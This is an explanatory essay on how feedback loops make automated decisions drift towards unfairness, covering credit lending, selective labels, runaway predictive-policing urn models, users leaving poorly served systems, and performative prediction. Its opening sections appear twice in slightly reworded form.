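# Simulating feedback loops in sociotechnical systems with system dynamics and causal models

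## Why a decision that is fair today can become unfair later

An automated decision system is software that makes or steers decisions about people, usually from a predictive model. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, police departments to decide where to patrol, and doctors to judge which patients are at risk from opioids. The decisions change people's circumstances, which become the data for later decisions. A system that treats two groups alike in its first month may therefore treat them quite differently ten years later, even if the software stays the same. Researchers try to foresee such changes by building a model of the software and its surroundings and simulating how they develop over time. Two older traditions, system dynamics and causal modelling, offer tools for this. System dynamics represents a problem as quantities that accumulate, drain and feed back on one another.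 A causal model specifies how each variable depends on others, so that researchers can compute what would happen under a different decision rule.

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and organisations that use it or are affected by it, and the rules that govern its use. In lending, for example, what happens to a borrower depends not only on the software but also on loan officers, credit bureaus, regulators and the borrowers themselves. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, treat recruitment as such a system and point out that unfairness can start in an organisation's procedures or a person's judgement as easily as in the AI.

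### A refusal, a default and a credit score

For example, a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank's program uses her credit score, a summary of her borrowing record, to predict how likely she is to repay. The prediction falls below a cut-off, so the bank refuses her. She still needs the money, so she applies to three other lenders. Each one checks her credit report, which lowers her score a little, and when she returns to the first bank she is further below the cut-off than before. Her neighbour gets a loan, but then loses his job and defaults. His score falls much further than hers, and lenders turn him down for years. The bank records his default and her refusal, and the next year it retrains the program on its records.

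*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar story to explain a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which a system's output changes its own later input. This loop is reinforcing because it amplifies a change. A lower score leads to a refusal, which lowers the score again. The same loop can also run upwards, since a repaid loan raises the score and makes the next loan easier to get. A balancing loop counteracts a change. For example, if the woman responds to her refusal by paying down her credit cards, her score recovers and the next bank may lend to her.

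The two downward routes differ greatly in strength. A refusal does not itself lower anyone's credit score, because lenders do not report refusals, according to *Does Getting Denied Credit Affect Your Credit Scores?*, a guide from the credit bureau Experian. The score falls because of the "hard inquiry", the lender's check of the credit report after an application, which counts towards a FICO score for one year. According to myFICO, the consumer site of the company behind the score, an inquiry lowers the score by less than five points for most people, on a scale from 300 to 850, and by somewhat more for people with few accounts or a short credit history.

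A missed debt payment lowers a credit score much more than a refusal does. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports the effect of a student loan going 90 days past due. Borrowers who started below 620 lost 87 points on average, and those who started at 760 or above lost 171. The mark stays on the credit report for seven years. Most of the loop's effect therefore comes through missed payments, as in the neighbour's case, and a model in which refusals hurt scores as much as defaults do would exaggerate the loop.

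The same student loans illustrate delay, the time between a cause and its visible effect. After a pandemic pause, American borrowers had to resume payments in October 2023, but for a year nobody reported missed payments to the credit bureaus. In late 2024 the scores looked healthy. Among borrowers who had been behind in 2019, the median score was 103 points higher than five years earlier. Yet 9.7 million borrowers were already behind on more than $250 billion of debt. The defaults reached credit reports only at the end of 2025, and about 3.6 million people defaulted within two quarters, according to the same blog's *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). Their average score fell from 567 to 476. No algorithm caused this drop, but a check of the scores in December 2024 would not have revealed the missed payments behind it.

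### Two tests of fairness, and ten years of lending

Fairness checks on lending software usually compare groups, and two criteria come up again and again. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equal opportunity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions among those in each group who would succeed, which in lending means those who would repay. In symbols, demographic parity requires

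|P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)| < ε

for some small tolerance ε. Equal opportunity has the same form, with "would repay" added to the condition on each side.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 50 would. The bank can choose between two rules.

| Rule | Group | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay | Approval rate | Approval rate among those who would repay |
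|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approvals | A | 80 | 60 | 57 | 60% | 71% |
| Equal approvals | B | 50 | 60 | 45 | 60% | 90% |
| Equal chances for repayers | A | 80 | 68 | 64 | 68% | 80% |
| Equal chances for repayers | B | 50 | 48 | 40 | 48% | 80% |

The equal-approvals rule satisfies demographic parity exactly and fails equal opportunity by 19 points. The other rule does the reverse, missing demographic parity by 20 points.

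Suppose the bank approves both groups at equal rates for a year, and that a repaid loan adds 20 points to a borrower's score while a default subtracts 90. In group B, 45 people repay and 15 default. They gain 900 points and lose 1,350 in total, so the group's average score falls by 4.5. In group A, 57 repay and 3 default, and the average rises by 8.7. The gap between the groups has grown by 13.2 points, even though the bank fully met its fairness test all year. Ten such years would add 132 points. If the bank keeps the cut-offs it set at launch, more and more of group B will fall below the group's cut-off, and approval rates will no longer be equal.

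But if a default lowers a score by 50 points instead of 90, group B's average *rises* by 1.5 points a year. The break-even is a drop of 60 points. Every figure in the table is the same in both cases, because a check made on one day doesn't measure how scores respond to loans, and that response determines whether the group's average rises or falls. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that situations calling for quite different verdicts on fairness can produce identical static measurements, and that only a causal or dynamic model can distinguish them.

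The sum above is a toy version of a model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They write the expected change in a group's average score as

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) the fraction of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) the change in score that a borrower at x can expect. They proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each leave the disadvantaged group better off, unchanged or worse off, depending on these quantities. They also stop after a single round, because over longer periods the wider economy may well swamp the effect of the lending rule. That is a fair warning against multiplying by ten as freely as I might on the back of an envelope.

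## Why a decision that is fair today can become unfair later

An automated decision system is software that makes or influences decisions about people, usually using a predictive model. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, police departments to decide where to patrol, and doctors to judge which patients are at risk from opioids. The decisions change people's circumstances, which become the data for later decisions. A system that treats two groups alike in its first month may therefore treat them differently ten years later, even if nobody changes the software. Researchers try to foresee such changes by simulating the software and its surroundings over time, and they can draw on two older traditions, system dynamics and causal modelling. System dynamics represents a problem as quantities that accumulate, drain and affect one another. Causal modelling specifies how each variable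 depends on others, so that researchers can compute what would follow from a different decision rule.

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and organisations that use it or are affected by it, and the rules that govern its use. In lending, for example, what happens to a borrower depends on the software, loan officers, credit bureaus, regulators and the borrowers themselves. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii et al., 2026) treats recruitment this way and points out that unfairness can start in an organisation's procedures or a person's judgement as well as in the AI.

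### A refusal, a default and a credit score

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan. The bank's program uses her credit score, a number that sums up her record as a borrower, to predict how likely she is to repay, and refuses her because the prediction is below a cut-off. She still needs the money, so she applies to three other lenders. Each checks her credit report, which lowers her score slightly, and when she returns to the first bank, its prediction is further below the cut-off. Her neighbour gets a loan, but then loses his job and defaults. His score falls much more than hers, and lenders turn him down for years. The next year, the bank retrains the program on records that include his default and her refusal.

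*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) uses a story much like this one to explain a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which a system's output changes its own later input. This loop is reinforcing because it amplifies a change. A lower score leads to a refusal, which lowers the score again. The same loop can also raise the score, since repaying a loan improves it and makes the next loan easier to get. A balancing loop counteracts a change. For example, if the woman responds to her refusal by paying down her credit cards, her score recovers and the next bank may approve her loan.

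The two downward routes differ greatly in strength. A refusal does not itself lower anyone's credit score, because lenders do not report refusals, according to *Does Getting Denied Credit Affect Your Credit Scores?*, a guide from Experian, one of the large credit bureaus. The drop comes from the "hard inquiry", the lender's look at the credit report after an application, which counts towards a FICO score for one year. According to myFICO, the consumer site of the company behind that score, the drop is less than five points for most people on a scale from 300 to 850, but can be greater for people with few accounts or a short credit history.

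Missing debt payments lowers a credit score more than being refused a loan does. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, measures what happens when a student loan goes 90 days past due. Borrowers who started below 620 lost 87 points on average, those who started at 760 or above lost 171, and the mark stays on the report for seven years. Most of the feedback therefore comes through missed payments, so a model in which refusals hurt scores as much as defaults do would exaggerate the loop.

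The same student loans illustrate delay, the time between a cause and its visible effect. After a pandemic pause, American borrowers had to start paying again in October 2023, but for a year nobody reported missed payments to the credit bureaus. In late 2024, 9.7 million borrowers were behind on more than $250 billion of debt, but credit scores did not yet reflect this. Among borrowers who had fallen behind in 2019, the median score was 103 points higher than five years earlier. According to *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), from the same blog, the defaults reached credit reports only at the end of 2025, and about 3.6 million people defaulted within two quarters. Their average score fell from 567 to 476. No algorithm caused this delay, but it would have hidden the missed payments from anyone who checked the scores in December 2024.

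### Two tests of fairness, and ten years of lending

Fairness checks on lending software usually compare groups, and two criteria come up again and again. Demographic parity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Equal opportunity asks for equal rates of favourable decisions among those in each group who would succeed, which in lending means those who would repay. In symbols, demographic parity requires

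|P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)| < ε

for some small tolerance ε. Equal opportunity has the same form, but counts only the people who would repay.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans. In group A, 80 of them would repay, and in group B, 50 would. The bank can choose between two rules.

| Rule | Group | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay | Approval rate | Approval rate among those who would repay |
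|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approvals | A | 80 | 60 | 57 | 60% | 71% |
| Equal approvals | B | 50 | 60 | 45 | 60% | 90% |
| Equal chances for repayers | A | 80 | 68 | 64 | 68% | 80% |
| Equal chances for repayers | B | 50 | 48 | 40 | 48% | 80% |

The equal-approvals rule satisfies demographic parity exactly but misses equal opportunity by 19 points. The other rule satisfies equal opportunity but misses demographic parity by 20 points.

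Suppose the bank approves both groups at equal rates for a year, and a repaid loan adds 20 points to a borrower's score while a default subtracts 90. In group B, 45 people repay and 15 default. Together they gain 900 points and lose 1,350, so the group's average score falls by 4.5. In group A, 57 repay and 3 default, so the average rises by 8.7. The gap between the groups grows by 13.2 points that year, even though the bank fully meets its chosen fairness test. Ten such years would add 132 points. If the bank keeps its original cut-offs, more and more of group B will fall below theirs, and the approval rates will no longer be equal.

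But if a default lowers a score by 50 points instead of 90, group B's average *rises* by 1.5 points a year. At 60 points, the average stays constant. Every figure in the table is the same in both cases, because a check made on one day doesn't measure how scores respond to loans, and that response determines whether the group's average rises or falls. In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018) make the general point that situations calling for quite different verdicts on fairness can produce identical static measurements, and that only a causal or dynamic model can distinguish them.

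The sum above is a toy version of a model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They write the expected change in a group's average score as

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) the fraction of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) the change in score that a borrower at x can expect. They proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each leave the disadvantaged group better off, unchanged or worse off, depending on these quantities. They also stop after a single round, because over longer periods the wider economy may swamp the effect of the lending rule. That is a good reason not to take the 132 points as a forecast.

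Groups can drift apart even when they start out equal. In the model in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025), chance alone opens a temporary gap between two equally placed groups, though they reach parity on average over the long run. If one group has a very small advantage through its networks, the gap can last.

### The loans that nobody made

No real bank could fill in the "would repay" column of the table for every applicant, because a bank learns about repayment only from the people to whom it lends. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for cases where they can see outcomes only for the people a decision favoured. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) recalls meeting this problem while advising a microlending company that wanted to compare a program with its loan officers. When the program would have refused a loan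 that an officer had made, the company could easily compare the two decisions by checking whether the borrower had paid. But it had no repayment records for applicants whom the officers had refused and the program would have accepted.

Repayment records leave out rejected applicants, who can be the majority. *Hidden Tails* (2026) gives figures for 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. From the repayment records alone, the default rate among all applicants could have been anything from 2%, if every rejected applicant would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

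A bank can always compute demographic parity, because it depends only on the bank's decisions. Equal opportunity also depends on whether each applicant would repay, which the bank can't observe for applicants it refuses. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that measuring the equal opportunity gap only among approved applicants always gives zero, because the approval rate among them is 100% in both groups. The bank can predict the missing outcomes instead, but errors in those predictions carry over into the measured gap, and they have a larger effect for a group that the bank refuses more often.

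Selective labels also help keep a loop going. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a group whose members are repeatedly refused loans and gradually stop applying. The lender then collects no new data on that group, so it cannot find out that its low opinion was wrong.

### What a test of the software leaves out

A test that looks only at a model's inputs and outputs misses a woman who shops around for a loan or a group that gives up applying. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticized their own field for this kind of omission in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a black box and abstract away whatever lies outside it. Fairness researchers had kept this habit and treated fairness as a property of the box. Selbst and his co-authors consider this a category error, because fairness belongs to social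 and legal systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and the software is one component of those systems.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst and colleagues, 2019) lists five "traps" that follow from ignoring the social context of a technical system, and two of them bear directly on drift. The framing trap is failing to model the whole system over which a fairness criterion is supposed to hold. For example, a tool that scores defendants before trial may come with a guarantee that racial disparity will stay under some percentage if certain thresholds are used. Judges follow such scores only some of the time, and if they depart from them more often for one group, the guarantee may not hold. The ripple effect trap is failing to see that a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous,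 or may resist it, and may use scores differently after seeing hundreds of them. The paper proposes the modest remedy of drawing the system's boundary around at least one social element as well as the technical one. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) took up the suggestion and named system dynamics as a way to do it.

Dobbe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking when a bias arises. Following Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's work from the 1990s, they distinguish pre-existing bias, which is already in the data, from emergent bias, which arises only once people use the system. They also include technical bias, which designers introduce when they turn people into numbers, for instance by using arrest records to measure crime. If group B's scores are low at launch because lenders treated its members badly for decades,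 that is pre-existing bias, while the 13 extra points a year are emergent bias. An engineer who cleans the training data addresses the pre-existing bias but may leave the emergent bias untouched. Dobbe and colleagues therefore treat emergent bias as a feedback problem, to be studied with the software and its environment coupled together.

### Running the loop on a computer

A simulation creates that coupling artificially. It starts with a table of real or invented applicants. In each round, the program applies the decision rule, randomly draws who repays, adjusts people's scores or wealth, and works out who will apply next. The next round starts with this changed population. Because each round involves chance, She and colleagues repeat the run many times with the same settings until the average result settles, then change a setting to see its effect.

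Palit and colleagues give two reasons for working this way. Existing credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance rule, so they cannot show how people would respond to a different one. A lender could measure long-term harm on live applicants only by deploying rules it expects to fail, which is ethically indefensible and breaks fair-lending regulations.

The second reason is a little too sweeping. D'Amour describes a trial design by Eli Ben-Michael and co-authors that randomizes whether a human official sees an AI recommendation, while the official still makes every decision. This is a defensible experiment on real cases. But it measures how well each decision-making arrangement classifies the current cases, and it assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on decisions about other people. A feedback loop that runs through a family's or neighbourhood's finances violates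 that assumption. Simulation is often the only way to foresee effects that build up over years and spread between people before anyone is harmed.

Whether to believe it is less clear. She and colleagues hold that the model of the environment need not be perfectly accurate, because the aim is to learn which assumptions matter. In the lending example, a few runs would show the bank that it needs to find out how much a default harms its borrowers, because that determines whether lending leads to decline or improvement. Selbst and colleagues are less hopeful, and warn that when nobody knows enough about the setting, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. It remains an open question whether anyone can foresee how an automated decision system will drift while there is still time to change it, and with what tools.

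## Kinds of feedback loop and how each carries bias forward

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the step of automated decision-making that they affect. In lending, for example, a refusal can discourage someone from applying again, a default lowers a credit score, and a loan that nobody made leaves no repayment record. The process begins when a person enters the system, for instance by applying for a loan. The person has some true quality that matters for the decision, such as the ability to repay, but the lender sees only features that stand in for it, such as a credit score. A model uses the features to make a prediction, and a rule, usually a cut-off, turns the prediction into a decision. Later the lender observes an outcome, such as repayment, and may add the features and the outcome to the data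 used to train the next model.

The decision can re-enter this process in five places.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | A group that lenders often refuse stops applying | Representation bias |
| Individual | The person's true qualities | A news feed shifts a reader's opinions | Historical bias |
| Feature | The measurements of a person, but not the quality behind them | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Measurement bias |
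| Model | Which cases join the training data | A lender records repayment only for the loans it made | Representation bias |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default | Measurement bias |

Representation bias means that the data leave out or undercount part of the population. Historical bias means that the data accurately describe an inequality that earlier unfair treatment produced. Measurement bias means that a feature or outcome measures the true quality less accurately for some people than for others. For example, arrests are a poor measure of crime if police arrest one group more readily.

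An outcome loop closes only if someone uses the altered outcome again, for example to retrain the model. A model loop exists only if the decision determines which cases join the data. If a lender could learn whether every applicant would have repaid, it would have no selective labels and therefore no model loop. Pagan and colleagues also call a loop "adversarial", without implying malice, if people change their behaviour to get a better decision, as when a borrower opens extra credit lines to improve a score.

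The simulations tested each loop separately on an imaginary video platform with 1,000 users in two groups. In most of them, group 1 was more interested in a certain video than group 2 (an average of 0.7 against 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the platform recommended it to anyone whose predicted interest was above 0.5. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed near that size. In the individual loop, recommendations shaped people's tastes, and interests moved towards opposite extremes. In the outcome loop, getting a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20%, and not getting one lowered it by 20%. The retrained model overestimated group 1's interest by about 0.2 and underestimated group 2's by about the same amount. In the model loop, predictions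 soon became accurate for group 1 but took far longer for group 2, because the platform collected clicks only from people it had shown the video to.

In Pagan and colleagues' setup, the feature loop *removed* a bias. The platform began by underestimating group 2's interest by 0.2, but each recommendation produced a new measurement, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. This setup assumes that the new measurements are accurate. If they had been as skewed as the old ones, the error would have stayed.

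Knowing whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing is also not enough to predict where it ends. A reinforcing loop can reach a limit and stop, and a balancing loop can oscillate indefinitely. Pagan and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether the whole system settles, and whether the state it settles in is desirable.

### A default that fits two kinds

The kinds of feedback loop are not always clearly separate. If a borrower defaults and his credit score falls, that is a feature loop. But if the lender also repossesses the car he drives to work and he loses his job, he is actually less able to repay, so the same default has started an individual loop too.

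The two cases need different remedies. If only the score has fallen, it understates his ability to repay, and a lender that gave less weight to old defaults would be fairer to him and might even make money. If his ability to repay has fallen too, the low score is accurate, and better measurement won't help him, though a repayment plan that let him keep the car might have.

Pagan and colleagues give a similar example from college admissions. A student who prepares for an entrance test may become better qualified, or only better at the test. They add that many researchers model a decision as changing people's qualifications when they mean that it changes the visible features. The classification covers every example in the 27 papers they reviewed, but they say it could be divided more finely. Lending alone can involve all five kinds of loop at once.

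Predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, is another hard case. Police record more crime where they patrol, which creates a model loop. If patrols also deter crime, they change the true crime rate, which creates an individual loop too. The best-known mathematical model of the problem omits deterrence.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent the crime records of two districts, A and B, as an urn of balls, with one colour for each district. Every morning the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. A's share of the balls is therefore both the chance that the officer goes to A and the software's estimate of A's share of crime.

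Suppose the districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball for each. The first discovery is equally likely to come from either district. If it comes from A, the urn then holds two balls for A and one for B, so the second discovery comes from A with probability 2/3. The chance that both come from A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both come from B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one from each. After ten discoveries, each of the eleven possible splits has probability 1/11, and in the long run A's share settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, one district's share of patrols settles above three-quarters, even though the crime rates are equal.

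This happens because nothing corrects A's share of the patrols. When A gets 80% of them, it also supplies 80% of the new discoveries, so the allocation looks right in the records.

Starting with more balls makes the outcome less random, but it also preserves any imbalance in the records. If the urn starts with *a* balls for A and *b* for B, A's long-run share follows a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which clusters around *a*/(*a* + *b*) and becomes narrower as the number of starting balls grows. Suppose the police patrolled A more heavily in the past, so the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B. A's long-run share then falls between about 50% and 70% in 95% of cases, so the old imbalance usually lasts even though the districts are equally safe.

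Now suppose the crime rates differ slightly, so that the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If A has n_A balls and B has n_B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

10 n_A / (10 n_A + 11 n_B),

which is always a little less than A's current share. With 60 balls against 40, it is 57.7%. A's share therefore tends to drift down, and Ensign and colleagues prove that with probability 1 it goes all the way to zero. However close the two rates are, the district with more crime eventually gets every patrol.

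The runaway can take a very long time, though. Leaving chance fluctuations aside, the urn that starts at 60 to 40 needs about 6,800 discoveries to reach an even split. One officer who finds a crime on about one day in ten would take nearly 180 years to make that many, and a hundred such officers would take just under two. B would get 90% of the patrols only after more than a hundred trillion discoveries. When crime rates are this close, the bias in the starting records matters far more in practice than the runaway. Ensign and colleagues' simulations reached the runaway within 1,000 days, but they used larger differences in crime and an urn from which old balls gradually disappear.

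Their correction is simple. When the officer discovers a crime, the police draw a second ball and record the crime only if that ball belongs to the *other* district. A discovery in A therefore counts with a probability equal to B's share of the urn, and the reverse. If p is A's share, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are

- for A: p × 10% × (1 − p)
- for B: (1 − p) × 11% × p

The factor p(1 − p) appears in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 whatever the current split, and the urn gradually fills up in that proportion. For example, suppose the police keep the 60–40 split for 1,000 days:

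| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes discovered | 60 | 44 |
| Share of discoveries that count | 40% | 60% |
| Crimes recorded | 24 | 26.4 |

A's share of the corrected records is 47.6%, which is correct, whereas the raw discoveries make A look like the more dangerous district. To make this correction, the police discard about half of their discoveries, and they discard more when patrols are more lopsided. They could instead keep every record and give it less weight the more often they patrol its district, which is a standard method in survey statistics.

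Residents also report crimes, and those reports do not depend on where the officer is. If reports carry half the weight in the records and match the true rates, A's share settles at 46.4% even without the correction. If they carry a tenth of the weight, it settles at 37.6%. Reports therefore reduce the runaway effect but don't remove the error.

The correction's weak point is its assumption that discoveries and reports follow the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and warn that the correction may then fail. For instance, if officers search people more aggressively in A, they will find more crime per visit, and the corrected urn will reproduce that difference as if it were a difference in crime rates.

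### When badly served users leave

The urn model keeps the population fixed and moves the patrols. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied a case in which the population itself changes. People stop using a speech recogniser that misunderstands them, so their voices drop out of the data for the next version. In each round, the expected number of users in a group is

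users next round = users now × ν(R) + b,

where R is the group's error rate, ν(R) the fraction of users who stay at that error rate, and b the number of newcomers.

Suppose the recogniser makes errors on 10% of what group A says and 30% of what group B says. Each month, 1,000 people from each group join, and the fraction of each group that leaves equals that group's error rate.

| Stage | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Users, A | Users, B | Overall accuracy |
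|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 10% | 30% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Long run, same model | 10% | 30% | 10,000 | 3,333 | 85% |
| Long run, after retraining | 5% | 50% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 91% |

In the second row, overall accuracy has risen only because group B makes up a smaller part of the average. The recogniser has not improved for either group. In the third row, the company has retrained the recogniser on its current users, most of whom belong to group A. It now fails group B half the time, yet overall accuracy is the highest so far. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) point out this effect in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*. A company that tracks only overall accuracy could mistake the loss of a whole group for progress.

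Retraining can create an accuracy gap even between groups that start out nearly equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' simulations, two groups of equal size began with similar and high accuracy. Small random differences left one group with slightly fewer users, and retraining then favoured the larger group. In most runs, the smaller group rapidly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds.

They explain this by saying that the fair state is unstable. Suppose a system must give every user the same number as its answer. Half its users want −1 and half want +1, the error is the squared distance from what a user wants, and a fraction e^(−error) of users stay. The answer 0 serves both halves equally well. If one half has 1% more users than this balance requires and the other has 1% fewer, the answer with the lowest average error moves slightly towards the larger half. That half then loses fewer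 users, and its surplus is about 1.1% in the next round. The surplus keeps growing until the answer suits only that half.

Faster departures can prevent this. If only a fraction e^(−2 × error) of users stayed each round, the surplus would shrink by about a third per round, because most users would be newcomers, who come equally from both halves. So what happens to the smaller group depends on how people respond to errors.

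To remedy this, Hashimoto and colleagues propose changing the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average error, to which a small group contributes little. Their method, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst average error that could result from reweighting the data within a set limit. Cases with large errors count for more, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation with two equal groups, this kept accuracy at about 80% for the worse-served group.

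They also tried it on an autocomplete system, with 1,000 responses from paid online workers who typed out tweets. For tweets in African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the researchers assigned the tweets, asked people whether they would stay, and simulated the later rounds from the answers. They consider the method unsuitable for loans or criminal justice, where the cases with the largest errors may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

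Users who leave one system may choose another. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican audience. The models in each pair then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model family. In a smaller experiment, pooling the feedback from everyone cut the difference from 32% to 4%. An earlier experiment had found that people's political identity predicts which AI model they choose. The researchers have so far only simulated the full loop, in which diverging models drive users further apart.

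### Predictions that change what they predict

Performativity is the tendency of a prediction, once acted on, to change what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the idea a mathematical form that can cover all five of Pagan's loops. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of people's features and outcomes after someone deploys it. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed. Here it depends on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues judge a model by its "performative risk", the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

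PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on that person.

A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data it brings about. Retraining on those data returns the same model, and its optimality "cannot be refuted" by the data it induces (*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, 2025). A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each candidate is judged on the data it would itself bring about. A bank can check for stability with data from one deployment, but to check for optimality it needs to know what would have happened under every other model.

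Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which translates easily into lending. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are strong and half are weak. On ordinary terms, 70% of strong borrowers repay and 30% of weak ones do. The bank's model predicts a repayment rate of 50% + θ for strong borrowers and 50% − θ for weak ones. The bank gives better terms to people with better predictions, which makes repayment easier, so the actual rate among strong borrowers is

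70% + 0.2 × θ,

and among weak borrowers it is 30% − 0.2 × θ. A model trained on the old data has θ = 20% and predicts that 70% of strong borrowers will repay. Thanks to the better terms, 74% do. The bank retrains and predicts 74%, and 74.8% repay. After a few more rounds it predicts 75%, and 75% repay. This model is stable.

The optimal model, meaning the one that is best for the accuracy of the bank's predictions rather than for borrowers, has θ = 33.3%. It predicts that 83% of strong borrowers will repay, when only 77% do. Although its predictions are too extreme, their average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because they push strong borrowers closer to certain repayment and weak borrowers closer to certain default. Only 23% of weak borrowers repay, compared with 25% under the stable model and 30% on ordinary terms.

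Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, and γ and β describe the shape of the error function (γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change). If the response is too strong, retraining may go back and forth for ever. In their example, everyone's outcome is 0 if the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 if it predicts less. The retrained model predicts 1, then 0, then 1 again. A navigation app that sends all its users to whichever road was empty an hour ago has much the same problem.

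The theorem also assumes that a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Cut-offs often break this assumption, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), because a tiny change in a prediction can turn an approval into a refusal. Lenders and courts routinely use cut-offs, so the guarantee is weakest for the decisions that fairness research focuses on most.

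Even when retraining settles, the resulting model may be poor, so a bank cannot conclude that its model is good just because it no longer changes from year to year. If the data respond only weakly to the model, every stable model lies close to the optimal one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model, and retraining reliably converges to it.

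*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension for cases where people adapt slowly, so that the data depend on the previous round as well as on the current model. This suits lending, where applicants may take years to work out how a new rule treats them. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded D(θ) in the real world by deploying a series of models and measuring the response to each. Researchers instead invent the response or add an invented response to a real dataset. The theorems still hold, but nobody has measured ε for a real bank.

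*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, distinguishes self-fulfilling from self-negating predictions. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that a patient will die, and the doctors withdraw treatment. The patient dies, and the retrained model assigns similar patients a higher risk of death. A model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted has the opposite effect. Staff give those patients extra care, fewer of them return, and the retrained model rates similar patients as low-risk. If the hospital then stops the extra care, readmissions rise again.

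### A feedback loop or ordinary drift?

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Recessions and pandemics alter who can repay a loan, and an ageing population alters who comes to a hospital. Machine-learning researchers call any change over time in the data that a model has to predict "concept drift", whatever its cause. A feedback loop is drift caused by the system's own decisions. The fall in American credit scores after the pandemic pause on student loans was drift but not a feedback loop, because it would have happened under any lending rule. When a group's scores fall because a bank lends to people who cannot repay, the fall is part of a loop, because a different rule would have produced different scores.

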